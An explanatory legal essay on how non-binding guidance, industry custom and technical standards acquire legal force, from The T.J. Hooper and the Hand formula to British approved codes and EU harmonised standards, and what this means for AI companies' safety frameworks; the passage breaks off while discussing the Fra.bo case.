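# How Non-Binding Technical Guidance Becomes Legally Binding, and Whether AI Companies' Safety Frameworks Will

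## Open-ended legal duties and the documents that fill them

Many laws impose duties in general words. Drivers must take reasonable care, employers must provide safe systems of work, and companies that hold personal data must protect it with "appropriate" measures. Lawyers call these duties open-textured. They bind as soon as the law takes effect, but their exact content stays open until a regulator or court applies them to particular facts. Anyone who has to act before then will look for help in non-binding documents, usually called soft law, such as official guidance, industry codes of conduct, and technical standards (published specifications of how to do something).

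Some soft law hardens, which means that departing from it comes to carry legal consequences. This can happen without any change to the document's wording. Several leading AI developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit severe risks, and legislators and courts now have to decide how much legal weight to give them. Legislators and courts have made the same kind of decision many times in older fields, from shipping to data protection.

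### Why legislatures choose open words

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the standard illustration of open texture, a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is much less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart distinguished a "core" of settled meaning from a "penumbra" of debatable cases. He argued that logic alone cannot settle the penumbra, so somebody has to decide whether "vehicle" covers roller skates and take responsibility for the decision.

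Lon Fuller of Harvard thought even the core was less secure than that. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) answered with an example that Schauer (2008) retells in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*: a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the rule was meant to exclude memorials. The dispute matters less for a duty to take "appropriate" measures, because nearly every case under such a duty is debatable and nobody can apply the duty without asking what it is for.

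Hart returned to the park example in *The Concept of Law*. The chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* explains why lawmakers should not even want a rule so detailed that it settles every case beforehand. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are incomplete too, and such a rule would settle the unforeseen cases, in Hart's phrase, "in advance, but also in the dark". For example, lawmakers who banned vehicles from the park had cars and buses in mind, and decided that quiet mattered more. They did not decide whether quiet also mattered more than letting a child use an electric toy car, because nobody had thought of one.

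Precise rules work well for some kinds of conduct. Killing matters more than almost anything else about the situation, so the law can ban it with a few exceptions. Drivers need a rule about which side of the road to use, but it hardly matters which side the rule picks. Workplace safety is harder to cover with precise rules because the right precaution depends on the size of the danger and the burden of preventing it, and both vary between workplaces. Hart described two techniques for such fields. The legislature can set a general aim, such as a "safe system" of work, and have an administrative body write binding rules for each industry. Or it can leave people to strike a reasonable balance, subject to correction by a court, as negligence law does. Under the second technique, people may learn what the duty required only when a court rules against them.

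Soft law falls between these techniques. Like a regulation, it is available before anyone acts, but it leaves the final decision to someone else.

Money comes into the choice as well. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of the two kinds of law. (Kaplow's "standards" are open-textured duties, not technical specifications.) Precise rules usually cost more to write. Open duties cost more to use, since each person has to work out what the duty requires before acting and each court has to work it out again afterwards. Suppose a precise rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, while an open duty costs *S* to write and *s* each time. The precise rule becomes the cheaper one when the number of applications exceeds

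(*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $100 each time it is applied, while an open-ended duty costs $100,000 to write and $1,000 each time. The duty is cheaper overall if it is applied fewer than 1,000 times. A legislature facing a new technology has a great deal to learn and few cases yet, so it has good reason to choose open-ended wording.

Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires than a duty whose content is settled only after they have acted. Guidance can save some effort for both legislatures and companies, because the legislature can write a general phrase and companies can easily find out what it means. But the guidance is much less useful if a court may later disagree with it, which gives companies a reason to want guidance with legal weight. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial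 Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, suspect that many AI firms call for technical standards partly to protect themselves from future lawsuits, and warn that such standards rarely provide that protection.

### What soft law is and who writes it

According to Láncos (2019), in *Snapshot of the EU Soft Law Research Landscape*, the most widely cited definition of soft law comes from the legal scholar Francis Snyder. He defines it as rules of conduct in instruments that have no binding force as such, but that aim at practical effects and may have indirect legal ones. *The Legal Effects of European Soft Law* reports that some lawyers reject the term as a contradiction, because they hold that law is binding by definition. They may be right about the vocabulary, but their objection doesn't explain how a document without binding force changes the outcome of a case. Several of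 the scholars Láncos surveys prefer to place texts on a spectrum from harder to softer.

A vague statute is still ordinary binding law. For example, a statutory duty of "appropriate" security is binding even though its content is unsettled, while the guide that explains the duty is soft law.

Who wrote a document matters because authors differ in what they know and what they stand to gain. Regulators and ministries write guidance on the law they administer, such as Britain's Highway Code for road users. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish technical standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 on the management of AI systems. Trade associations write specifications for their own members. The Master Car Builders' Association wrote specifications for the couplers and brakes of American railway cars, and Hurwitz and Lu recount that its work later became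 part of federal law.

International bodies issue principles and declarations. The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have 47 adherents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes them as soft law, in contrast to the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty that binds the parties that ratify it. Finally, individual companies publish policies for themselves, including the frontier safety frameworks.

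*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites one count of more than 600 soft-law programmes for AI and another of more than 1,400 AI technical standards from four standards bodies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts instruments by formal legal status and leaves out voluntary codes unless following one creates a formal presumption of compliance with a binding obligation already in force. That test is workable for a survey, but it would miss much of what happens in court, because a formal presumption is only one of at least five ways a non-binding document can acquire legal effect.

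### Five routes to legal effect

In lawsuits over accidents, courts usually treat the document as evidence of what was reasonable. To decide whether a defendant took enough care, a court can look at what the published guidance recommended, or at what the trade usually did, as American judges did in a 1932 case about tugboats without radio sets. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported American decisions on injuries involving technology and found that compliance with a technical standard is almost never conclusive, and that non-compliance is rarely enough by itself. Their sample is fairly small, and since it contains only reported decisions, it cannot show how often defendants settled because of a technical standard.

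Evidence can help either side in a court case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of the Hiroshima reporting framework, under which AI developers publish accounts of how they manage risk. An organisation that has published one can point to it in court as a record of the care it took.

A stronger route is a duty to take the document into account. In the 1989 *Grimaldi* case, the European Court of Justice held that national courts must consider formal European recommendations when they decide cases. It did not explain how far the duty goes. Commentators soon concluded, as Láncos reports, that a judge need not interpret national law to fit the recommendation, although at least one scholar disagrees. On the narrower reading, a judge is only forbidden to ignore the recommendation.

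Legislatures can go further by attaching a presumption to the document or shifting the burden of proof, which is the duty to prove a disputed point. Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets the safety regulator approve codes of practice, including those written by others. Failing to follow an approved code is not in itself an offence. But if prosecutors prove such a failure on a point that matters to their case, the court must take that point as proved unless it is satisfied that the defendant met the legal requirement in some other way. This rule applies only in criminal proceedings.

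Under Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, an AI system that conforms to officially recognised European technical standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. A company that doesn't follow the standards loses this "presumption of conformity", but it is not presumed under Article 40 to be in breach.

A law incorporates an outside document by reference when it names the document and orders people to comply with it. The document's contents then become part of the law. The 1974 Act allows safety regulations to refer to a document "as revised or re-issued from time to time", so whoever revises the document also changes the law. In the United States, incorporation can also affect private lawsuits, because breaking a statute or regulation can by itself establish carelessness if the rule aims to protect people like the plaintiff from the type of harm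 that occurred. Obeying the rule does not by itself disprove carelessness. Hurwitz and Lu stress that courts treat the rule as a minimum and may require more.

None of these routes is necessary where a company has made a promise of its own. If it publishes a policy and then breaks it, an opponent can use the policy against it. The lawyer Liz Och warned in Corporate Compliance Insights in April 2026 that plaintiffs may cite a firm's internal AI policies and aspirational public statements as evidence of the standard of care, the level of caution that negligence law requires. They may also argue that such language is a duty the firm imposed on itself. Och is forecasting arguments rather than reporting judgments. This route also has a weakness, because a company can usually rewrite its own promise. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, according to the list in *The Conscience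 Fallacy* (2026), and Meta's had changed its title by October.

### A scale of hardness

The routes describe how a document gets into a legal dispute. This table ranks how much the document matters once it is there. Its four steps are enough to compare very different fields, and a document hardens as it moves down the rows.

| Step | Effect of departing from the document | Who has to persuade the court |
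|---|---|---|
| 1. Relevant evidence | The court may weigh the departure along with everything else | The side that alleges a breach |
| 2. Departure needs reasons | The departing party must show that it considered the document and had good grounds for doing something else | The departing party on its reasons, the other side on the rest |
| 3. Departure is presumed a breach | The departing party loses unless it met the duty in another way | The departing party |
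| 4. Departure is a breach | The departing party loses, however good its alternative | The other side, but only on the fact of the departure |

An invented case illustrates the differences. A small clinic keeps its patients' records on a computer system. The law requires it to take "appropriate" security measures without defining "appropriate". The regulator's non-binding guide recommends two-step login, which requires a password and a code sent to the user's phone. The clinic uses only passwords. A thief gets a receptionist's password and copies 4,000 records, and the regulator brings a case against the clinic.

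If the guide is only relevant evidence, the regulator can show it to the court and argue that a careful clinic would have followed it. Britain's *Road Traffic Act 1988* gives the Highway Code this status. Breaking the Code is not in itself a crime, but any party to a case may use the breach as evidence of liability. The clinic might answer that its system accepts logins only from computers inside the building, and that it investigates unusual downloads. The regulator has to prove that these measures were not good enough, so if the experts on the two sides leave the judge undecided, the clinic wins.

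Now suppose the law obliges clinics to have regard to the guide and to give reasons for departing from it. A memo written before the theft would help the clinic if it explained, for example, that staff may not carry phones in the treatment rooms and that the clinic therefore restricted logins to its own computers. A clinic that never opened the guide would be in trouble even if its security was tolerable, because it would have no reasons to give. *Grimaldi* imposes a slightly weaker duty, since it requires judges to consider a recommendation but leaves open how fully they must explain a departure.

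Under a presumption of breach, the regulator only has to prove that the clinic had no two-step login. The clinic must then satisfy the court that its other measures were appropriate. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the clinic now loses, whereas it would have won if the guide were only evidence. It will also need to pay for an expert, which may well cost a small clinic more than installing two-step login would have. So a presumption can work much like a command for those who cannot afford to rebut it, while a large hospital with its own security staff can still choose other measures.

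At the last step, a regulation incorporates the guide and requires every clinic to use two-step login as the guide describes it. The restricted computers and the download checks no longer count as a defence, though they might persuade the regulator to ask for a smaller fine. The clinic now knows what it must do, but it is no longer free to do something better instead. If a safer login method appears next year and the guide does not mention it, switching to it could be a breach. Some open texture remains, because someone will still have to decide whether a nurse who unlocks a phone with a fingerprint and taps "approve" has taken one step or two.

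## Industry practice and official codes as proof of carelessness, from 1932

To decide whether a firm took reasonable care, a court often starts with what other firms do. A precaution that most of the trade takes is probably affordable and useful, so a firm that skipped it needs a good reason. The same reasoning can also protect a careless firm, because if nobody in the trade takes the precaution, each firm can point to the others. The leading American case on this problem concerned two tugboats.

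### Tugboats without radios

On 7 March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, heading north, each pulling three barges full of coal. The weather was good when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, a sheltered anchorage, around midnight on 8 March. By noon the next day they were near Atlantic City in a gale, and it was too late to turn back. The last barge in each tow sprang a leak, and both sank on 10 March after their crews had escaped.

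The owners of the coal sued the barge company, which sued the owner of the tugs. The barges were in bad condition, and the barge company bore part of the loss. Whether the tugs' owner was also at fault depended on the weather forecasts that the government broadcast by radio twice a day. The morning forecast on 8 March predicted increasing winds from the east and southeast, and four other tugs on the same route took shelter behind the breakwater. The evening forecast was worse, with winds "fresh to strong". The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* received neither forecast. The only radio on each tug belonged to its master, and neither radio worked properly.

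Federal law required radios only on ships carrying fifty or more people, so the case depended on whether the tugs' owner had taken reasonable care. The trial judge, Coxe, in *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, heard from one tug master that 90 per cent of coastal tugs had radios. He found that carrying one was an almost universal practice, which meant the owner had fallen behind the rest of the trade. On appeal, Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, found "no custom at all", because only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the others left it to their crews. Custom can be hard to establish even when the facts are fairly clear: the judges disagreed because Coxe counted tugs that had a radio on board and Hand counted owners who provided one.

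The tugs' owner could argue that it had been as careful as nearly all its competitors. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, so a trade cannot set its own standard of care. "Courts must in the end say what is required," he wrote, and some precautions are so necessary that a firm is at fault for omitting them even if every other firm omits them too. The radio was clearly such a precaution, because it cost little, worked reliably if maintained, and gave warnings that a tug could get in no other way. Those warnings mattered because a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges had little power to manoeuvre once a storm arrived.

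Hand did not need to say that a whole trade may lag behind in order to decide the case. Practice was divided, so he could simply say that the owners who thought radios necessary were right and the others "too slack". His broader remarks therefore did not bind later courts, but those courts adopted them anyway, and the remarks gained legal force much as soft law does. Hurwitz and Lu describe the case as if the trade had a custom of going without radios, but the opinion records no custom either way.

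### The Hand formula

Courts still needed a method for deciding, and Hand offered one fifteen years later in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), another case about barges. It was decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her lines badly. All six barges drifted off, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

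The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless to leave her unattended. Earlier decisions pointed both ways, and the Second Circuit concluded that no general rule was possible because the danger varied with the place and the time. It compared three quantities instead: the probability *P* that the barge breaks away, the loss *L* that follows if she does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is careless if it omits a precaution for which

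*B* < *P* × *L*.

The opinion contains no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the barge has a 1 in 500 chance of breaking loose and sinking on a busy working day, and that sinking would cost $40,000. The expected loss is $80 a day. If keeping a bargee on board costs $10 a day, the owner should keep one there. On a quiet night the chance might be 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is then only $4, so the owner may let the bargee go home.

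The formula needs one refinement, because few precautions remove a risk completely. The bargee of the *Anna C* could not have stopped the barges from drifting away. He could only have noticed the leak and called for the pumps. Suppose that would have saved the barge three times out of four. His presence during the day is then worth $60 rather than $80. In general, the burden should be compared with the loss that the precaution prevents:

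*B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*,

where *P*₀ is the probability of the loss without the precaution and *P*₁ is the probability with it.

The Second Circuit held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless he had some excuse for being away. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The court left open what the rule should be at night, but suggested that custom should control if bargees customarily went ashore then. So even the opinion that gave negligence law its best-known formula left a role for custom. Custom is useful in practice because courts seldom have good figures for *P*, *L* and *B*, and the habits of people who face the same risk every day are some evidence of what those figures would be.

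### Custom against a landlord

In July 1976 Vincent Trimarco, a tenant in the Bronx, was sliding open the glass door of his bathtub enclosure to get out when it shattered and severely injured him. The door was ordinary glass but looked the same as safety glass. A jury set the damages at $400,000 and took off 40 per cent because it thought Trimarco was partly at fault. The intermediate appeals court dismissed the case. It reasoned that even if other landlords had switched to safety glass, this one had no duty to replace an old door unless somebody had warned him of the danger or a similar accident had happened in the building.

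New York's highest court disagreed, holding in *Trimarco v. Klein* (Fuchsberg, 1982) that the evidence of custom was enough for a jury to find the landlord careless. An expert had testified that shatterproof materials came into common use for bathroom enclosures in the early 1950s. The landlord's own managing agent agreed that since at least 1965, landlords installing shower glass customarily used plastic or safety glass. Safety organisations and federal agencies had also published warnings about ordinary glass in bathrooms, which were not binding but helped to show what a landlord could have known.

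Fuchsberg reasoned that custom is persuasive because it reflects the experience of many people, shows that a precaution works in practice, and gives others in the trade a chance to learn about it. In terms of Hand's formula, a precaution that many firms already take probably has a low *B*, and a firm in the same business can hardly say that it had never heard of the danger. The custom need not be universal, as long as it is fairly well defined and the defendant knew or should have known of it.

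But showing that a landlord followed or ignored a custom doesn't settle whether the landlord was careless. Customs "run the gamut of merit like everything else", so the jury must still decide whether the custom itself is reasonable.

Trimarco still had to go through a second trial on who was at fault, because the first jury had been told about a statute that did not cover his door. The statute had required safety glass in new bathroom enclosures in New York since July 1973, but it exempted doors already in place. The trial judge let the jury consider it along with the other evidence. Fuchsberg held that this was unfair to the landlord, even though the judge had explained the statute's limits. The jury could still hear about the non-binding bulletins, probably because jurors can discount a bulletin more easily than an act of the legislature.

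### What 107 American decisions show

A written technical standard is more definite than a custom, so one might expect courts to give it more weight. To check, Hurwitz and Lu searched reported decisions on Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" in the same sentence as "liability", and for the names of standards bodies alongside terms such as "safer alternative design". They reviewed the results by hand and kept 107 cases in which the court seriously discussed whether a standard mattered.

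The sample is limited by its size and its reliance on reported decisions. Searching for "industry standard" also misses opinions that describe the same thing in other words, and the cases come from many states with different law. Hurwitz and Lu give categories and examples but don't tally the results, so their conclusion that compliance is "almost never" conclusive is a reading of the cases.

The survey also used a language model, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, to look for further patterns and write a first draft of the results after people had summarised the cases and outlined the findings. A human author then revised the draft. The prompts included checks, such as asking the model whether it was making anything up, but some errors remained. One footnote cites a case called *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*, which appears to combine two separate cases. Another attributes the quotation "collective and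 cumulative learning" to *The T.J. Hooper*, which does not contain it. A lawyer should check any citation before relying on it. The main finding is more reliable because it agrees with *The T.J. Hooper*, *Trimarco* and many later decisions.

In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), a federal court in Georgia found ISO standards trustworthy and relevant, but would not instruct the jury that violating them automatically proved carelessness. The same year, a Washington appeals court rejected the opposite argument, that a defendant who obeys the applicable regulations has taken reasonable care.

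Hurwitz and Lu draw a checklist of seven questions from the cases, several of them about whether the document fits the dispute. A court will ask whom a standard is for. In *Whyte v. Stanley Works* (2003), a manufacturer wanted to use a published standard for hammers to show that a customer had misused one. The court excluded the standard because the jury might have thought it bound the customer. Parties often have similar disputes over federal workplace safety rules, which apply to employers. Some courts don't let anyone use these rules to judge the maker of a machine, while others allow it when the rule concerns a safety feature of the product.

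A standard's timing also matters, but how much depends on what the standard is meant to prove. Mississippi's Supreme Court held in 2002 that an electrical standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let an injured person's side use a standard that came out after the machine to show that a safer design had been possible, not what the maker knew at the time.

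Courts also ask who wrote the standard and how. The *Bhoodai* court was impressed by ISO's process. In 2003, a Wisconsin court was more doubtful about a supposed consensus standard, partly because of evidence about who sat on the committee. Even a good standard is of little use if the expert witness cannot connect it to the facts. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond Corp.* (2001), a federal court excluded an expert who had listed the relevant standards in a report but never applied them. Hurwitz and Lu expect that AI standards will also enter lawsuits mainly through experts.

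A standard's effect also depends on the legal theory behind the claim and on whether a legislature has given the standard extra force. Texas law presumes that a car maker is not liable if the car met the relevant federal safety standards, but in *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021) the court let the plaintiff challenge that presumption with evidence that a standard was inadequate. Michigan went further for medicines. In a 2003 case, its courts applied a statute that protected the maker of any drug approved by the federal regulator, with a few exceptions. This protection was a safe harbour, a rule that shields those who follow a named framework, and it came from the legislature rather than from the courts' own view of reasonable care.

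Complying with an accepted standard helps a defendant more when the plaintiff seeks punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim. These usually require something close to conscious disregard of a danger, which is hard to prove against a firm that followed the standard, even if it was careless.

### Claims that do not depend on carelessness

American product law often allows an injured person to sue without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Under strict liability, the manufacturer is liable if a defect in the product caused the injury. This raises the question of whether evidence about standards belongs in the case.

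The best-known affirmative answer is in section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement has no force until a court adopts it. Under section 4, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the court should consider that but may still find a defect. Hurwitz and Lu cite the section as support for using industry standards, but its wording covers only statutes and regulations, so it applies to a private technical standard only if a law adopts that standard.

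In strict liability cases over product design, Pennsylvania's courts exclude evidence that the product met government regulations or industry standards. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2023), a carpenter had fallen from a mobile scaffold, and the manufacturer wanted to present such evidence to the jury. The state's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may not use it to show that a design is safe enough when its risks are weighed against its usefulness. The court reasoned that compliance is evidence of the manufacturer's conduct and a standards body's opinion, neither of which is at issue in strict liability.

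The court was right that a jury may hear "it met the standard" as "the company did nothing wrong". But the product and the maker's conduct are harder to separate than the court suggests, because a good technical standard may rest on years of tests of how scaffolds fail, and those tests provide information about the product. California's middle position looks easier to defend. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), the state's Supreme Court allowed evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as showing whether a safer design was feasible and what it would cost, but not to show that the maker had been careful.

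These differences matter to a company deciding whether to follow a standard, because the same test certificate may help it in one state and be kept from the jury in another. In Pennsylvania, whether the jury sees the certificate may depend on which claim the plaintiff brings, because evidence of compliance remains admissible in an ordinary negligence case.

### A company's own rules

Many companies write safety rules for themselves that are stricter than the law or their trade requires. Courts generally treat those rules like outside standards, as relevant evidence that does not settle the case. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a Massachusetts criminal case, a company's truck with no working reversing alarm backed over a police officer and killed him. No law required the alarm, but the company's own safety rules did, and the state's highest court let the prosecution use the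 violation of those rules as evidence of negligence.

Plaintiffs sometimes go further and argue that a company took on a legal duty when it adopted a policy. This is harder to establish, because they must usually prove that somebody relied on the company's promise or that its conduct increased the danger. Hurwitz and Lu discuss a 2017 case in which the court rejected plaintiffs' theory that the seed company Syngenta had undertaken to follow an industry policy.

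The objection to using internal rules at all is old. In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), Minnesota's Supreme Court refused to let a plaintiff use a streetcar company's private rules against it. The court reasoned that a company's rules may require more than the law does, and that if this counts against the company, its safest course is to have no rules. New York's highest court took a narrower view in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), holding that breaking an internal rule is no evidence of negligence where the rule requires more than reasonable care.

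The worry is reasonable, but a complete ban would exclude useful evidence. A company's rule about reversing alarms shows that somebody there knew trucks could back into people and thought an alarm was worth its cost. Jurors can consider the rule as evidence of that without treating every breach as carelessness. It is less certain that they will keep the two uses separate, and a cautious lawyer may still advise a company to write "should consider" where its engineers wrote "must". The frontier safety frameworks are internal rules that companies have chosen to publish, so lawyers may give the same advice about them.

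### Approved codes in British safety law

American courts worked out the status of custom and standards case by case, while Britain's Parliament addressed it directly in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and failing to do so is a crime.

The Court of Appeal had already explained the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The court compared the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it. This resembles Hand's formula but favours safety more, because an employer may leave out a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. On the invented night-time figures for the barge, Hand's formula does not require $10 of care to prevent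 $4 of expected loss. The British test might, since $10 is only two and a half times $4. The court did not say what multiple counts as gross.

Under section 40, once prosecutors have proved that employees faced a real risk, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Employers therefore have a strong interest in knowing beforehand what else they might be expected to do, and approved codes of practice help with that. Under section 16, the safety regulator can approve a code only after consulting others and getting a minister's consent, and it must announce which legal duties the code is for. These requirements give the code a better claim to authority than the habits of a trade, which may exist only because they are convenient.

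Section 17 then gives the code its legal effect. For example, the approved code on legionella, bacteria that can grow in a building's water system and cause fatal pneumonia, calls for a written scheme to control any risk they pose. If a hotel has no such scheme and guests or staff fall ill, prosecutors can quickly prove that it is missing. The hotel then has to show that it controlled the risk in some other way, for instance by having an engineer check the water temperature every day and flush unused pipes every week.

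Where a duty depends on what is reasonably practicable, the employer already had the burden of proof, and the code makes that burden more specific. Without the code, the employer would have to defend its precautions against whatever alternatives the prosecution suggested. Because of the code, it knows years earlier which alternative it will face, and can either adopt it or collect evidence that its own precautions are as good. This is the third step on the scale of hardness.

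An injured worker cannot sue for breach of the Act's general duties and usually has to claim compensation in negligence instead. Section 17 does not apply to negligence claims, and a code is again one piece of evidence among others, though it can still decide the case.

### A noise code that protected employers

In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), knitting workers from Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire claimed that years of factory noise between 85 and 90 decibels had damaged their hearing. Decibels are logarithmic, so 90 carries about three times as much sound energy as 85. A government code from 1972 had set the limit at 90, averaged over an eight-hour day. The code was older than the 1974 Act and had no special legal status. It also described 90 decibels as the maximum acceptable level rather than a desirable one, and specialists knew that some people would lose hearing below it.

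The trial judge held that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when stricter European rules were on their way, but that two larger companies that knew more about the danger should have acted by 1985. A British technical standard published in 1976 had made it possible to estimate the harm from noise below 90 decibels, and the Court of Appeal thought employers should have used it and protected their workers by 1978.

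The Supreme Court restored the later date for ordinary employers by three votes to two. Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment, considered the code to be clear official guidance that a reasonable employer could rely on. The workers had also sued under the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as reasonably practicable. The majority held that "safe" had to be judged by the knowledge and standards of the time.

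Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented. They thought that a workplace that was damaging people's hearing was not safe, whatever employers then believed, and that employers had to prove they could not reasonably have prevented the damage. That would have been difficult, since ear protectors were already on the market. The dissent is more persuasive about what the workers needed. The majority's strongest point is fairness to employers, who had been given a number by the government and would have had to work out for themselves that it was too high.

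The decision does not contradict *The T.J. Hooper*, because the employers relied on a government limit, not just on each other's practices. Lord Dyson, who joined Lord Mance in the majority, wrote that following an official code will often be a defence to a negligence claim, but that no rule of law makes it one automatically. A code may fail to protect a defendant if interested parties lobbied to weaken it, if everyone in the field had become resigned to the danger, or if the code had fallen behind the science.

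## Technical standards in product safety law, from 1985

The employers in *Baker* did not learn until 2011 whether following the noise code in the 1980s would protect them. European product law is meant to settle that kind of question before a manufacturer sells anything. If a product follows a technical standard that the European Commission has officially recognised, national authorities must presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

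Before this system, the European Community tried to write detailed common rules for each type of product, so that a firm could sell the same machine in every member country. Every government had to agree to every rule. In March 1985 the British trade minister Paul Channon told Parliament that progress had been "disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985). Six weeks later the member governments agreed on a different method, which became known as the New Approach.

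### From a safety requirement to a technical standard

In its *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), the Council of the European Communities decided that product laws should state only the "essential safety requirements" and leave the technical detail to private standards bodies, chiefly the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its counterpart for electrical products, CENELEC. A harmonised standard is one that these bodies write for this purpose at the Commission's request.

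A standard for crushed stone went through all the steps, as the Court of Justice of the European Union described in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). A 1988 directive required construction products to be fit for their intended use, so that properly designed buildings would be safe. In July 1998 the Commission asked CEN for standards on aggregates, the stone and gravel that builders use, and listed the products and properties that the standards had to cover. CEN had to get its work programme approved, report every year, and show the Commission its final drafts.

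CEN approved the standard in September 2002. Among other things, it set categories for the stone's maximum sulphur content and named a laboratory test for measuring it. In March 2003, nearly five years after the process began, the Commission published the standard's reference (little more than its number and title) in the EU's Official Journal. Stone that met the standard could then carry the CE mark and be sold throughout the EU, and no member state could add its own requirements.

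Authorities can still act against a product that follows the standard if they find it dangerous. Under the 1985 resolution, they must then tell the Commission whether the maker applied the standard wrongly or the standard itself is flawed. If the standard is flawed, the Commission can withdraw its reference to it, and everyone who relied on the standard loses the presumption.

### The cost of using another method

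Harmonised standards are formally voluntary, but a firm that uses another method has "an obligation to prove" that its products meet the essential requirements. The Council expected an independent body to provide this proof, even if the firm had a good reason for departing from the standard, such as a new invention.

Under the EU's 2009 directive on toy safety, a toymaker that has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements can check the toy and declare its conformity without outside help. If it has applied them only in part, it must have an independent body examine the design.

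Suppose the examination and supporting tests cost €40,000, and the toymaker's own design saves 50 cents a toy. The firm must sell more than 80,000 toys to come out ahead, and the examiner may reject the design. A small firm will therefore usually follow the standard. Shops that buy the toys add to the pressure, because they can ask for a standard by its number much more easily than they can assess an engineer's report.

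In practice, a harmonised standard comes close to the third step on the scale of hardness, although the law does not presume that a firm is in breach if it departs from the standard.

### A general duty to sell only safe products

Many ordinary products, such as candles, blinds and furniture, have no detailed European safety law of their own. They fall under *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024. Its central duty is that businesses may put "only safe products" on the market.

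A product is safe if, in foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only the minimum risk compatible with its use, and that risk is acceptable and consistent with strong protection of health and safety. This definition leaves much open. Authorities must consider factors such as the product's design and instructions, whether children are likely to use it, and, where relevant, its cybersecurity and its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". But they cannot call a product dangerous merely because a safer one exists.

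Under Article 7, a product that follows a European standard whose reference is in the Official Journal is presumed safe, but only for the risks that the standard covers. For example, a window blind that follows a standard on cords that could strangle a child is not presumed safe with respect to lead in its paint. If no such European standard exists, a product can be presumed safe if it meets the national safety law of the country where it is on sale. In either case, authorities may still act if there is evidence of danger, so the presumption is weaker than a safe harbour.

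Article 8 matters more for soft law in general. It applies where there is no presumption, and it lists what authorities must take into account. The list includes European standards without a published reference, international and national standards, voluntary certification schemes, Commission guidelines, the sector's codes of good practice, the state of the art, the opinions of scientific bodies and consumers' reasonable expectations. Article 8 does not rank these sources, and several of them can be created without any government's approval.

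Suppose a firm sells weighted blankets for toddlers, which no recognised standard or national law covers. A trade association's code advises that a blanket should weigh at most a tenth of the child's weight, but the firm's blanket weighs twice that. An inspector must consider both the code and an expert committee's opinion that toddlers should not use weighted blankets at all. The firm could lose a dispute over the blanket's safety because it ignored the code, but a competitor that followed the code could also lose because of the committee's opinion.

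This is a duty to take documents into account, much like the one *Grimaldi* placed on national judges. Before selling a product, the manufacturer must analyse its risks and write a technical file, which it must keep for ten years. Where the risks warrant it, the file must list the standards, guidelines and codes the manufacturer applied, and if it applied only part of one, identify which part. This makes the duty easier to enforce, because an inspector can quickly see what the manufacturer chose to leave out.

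### The Court of Justice and private standards

The New Approach was based on the assumption that standards were private, voluntary documents. In a series of judgments starting in 2012, the Court of Justice paid more attention to how standards worked in practice.

The first concerned Fra.bo, an Italian maker of copper fittings for water and gas pipes. The DVGW, a private association for the German gas and water industry, had cancelled the certificate for one of Fra.bo's fittings because the company had not put it through a new 3,000-hour durability test. According to a question in the European Parliament (2007), a leading Italian manufacturer could not sell its pipe joints in Germany because the DVGW demanded more than the relevant European standard.

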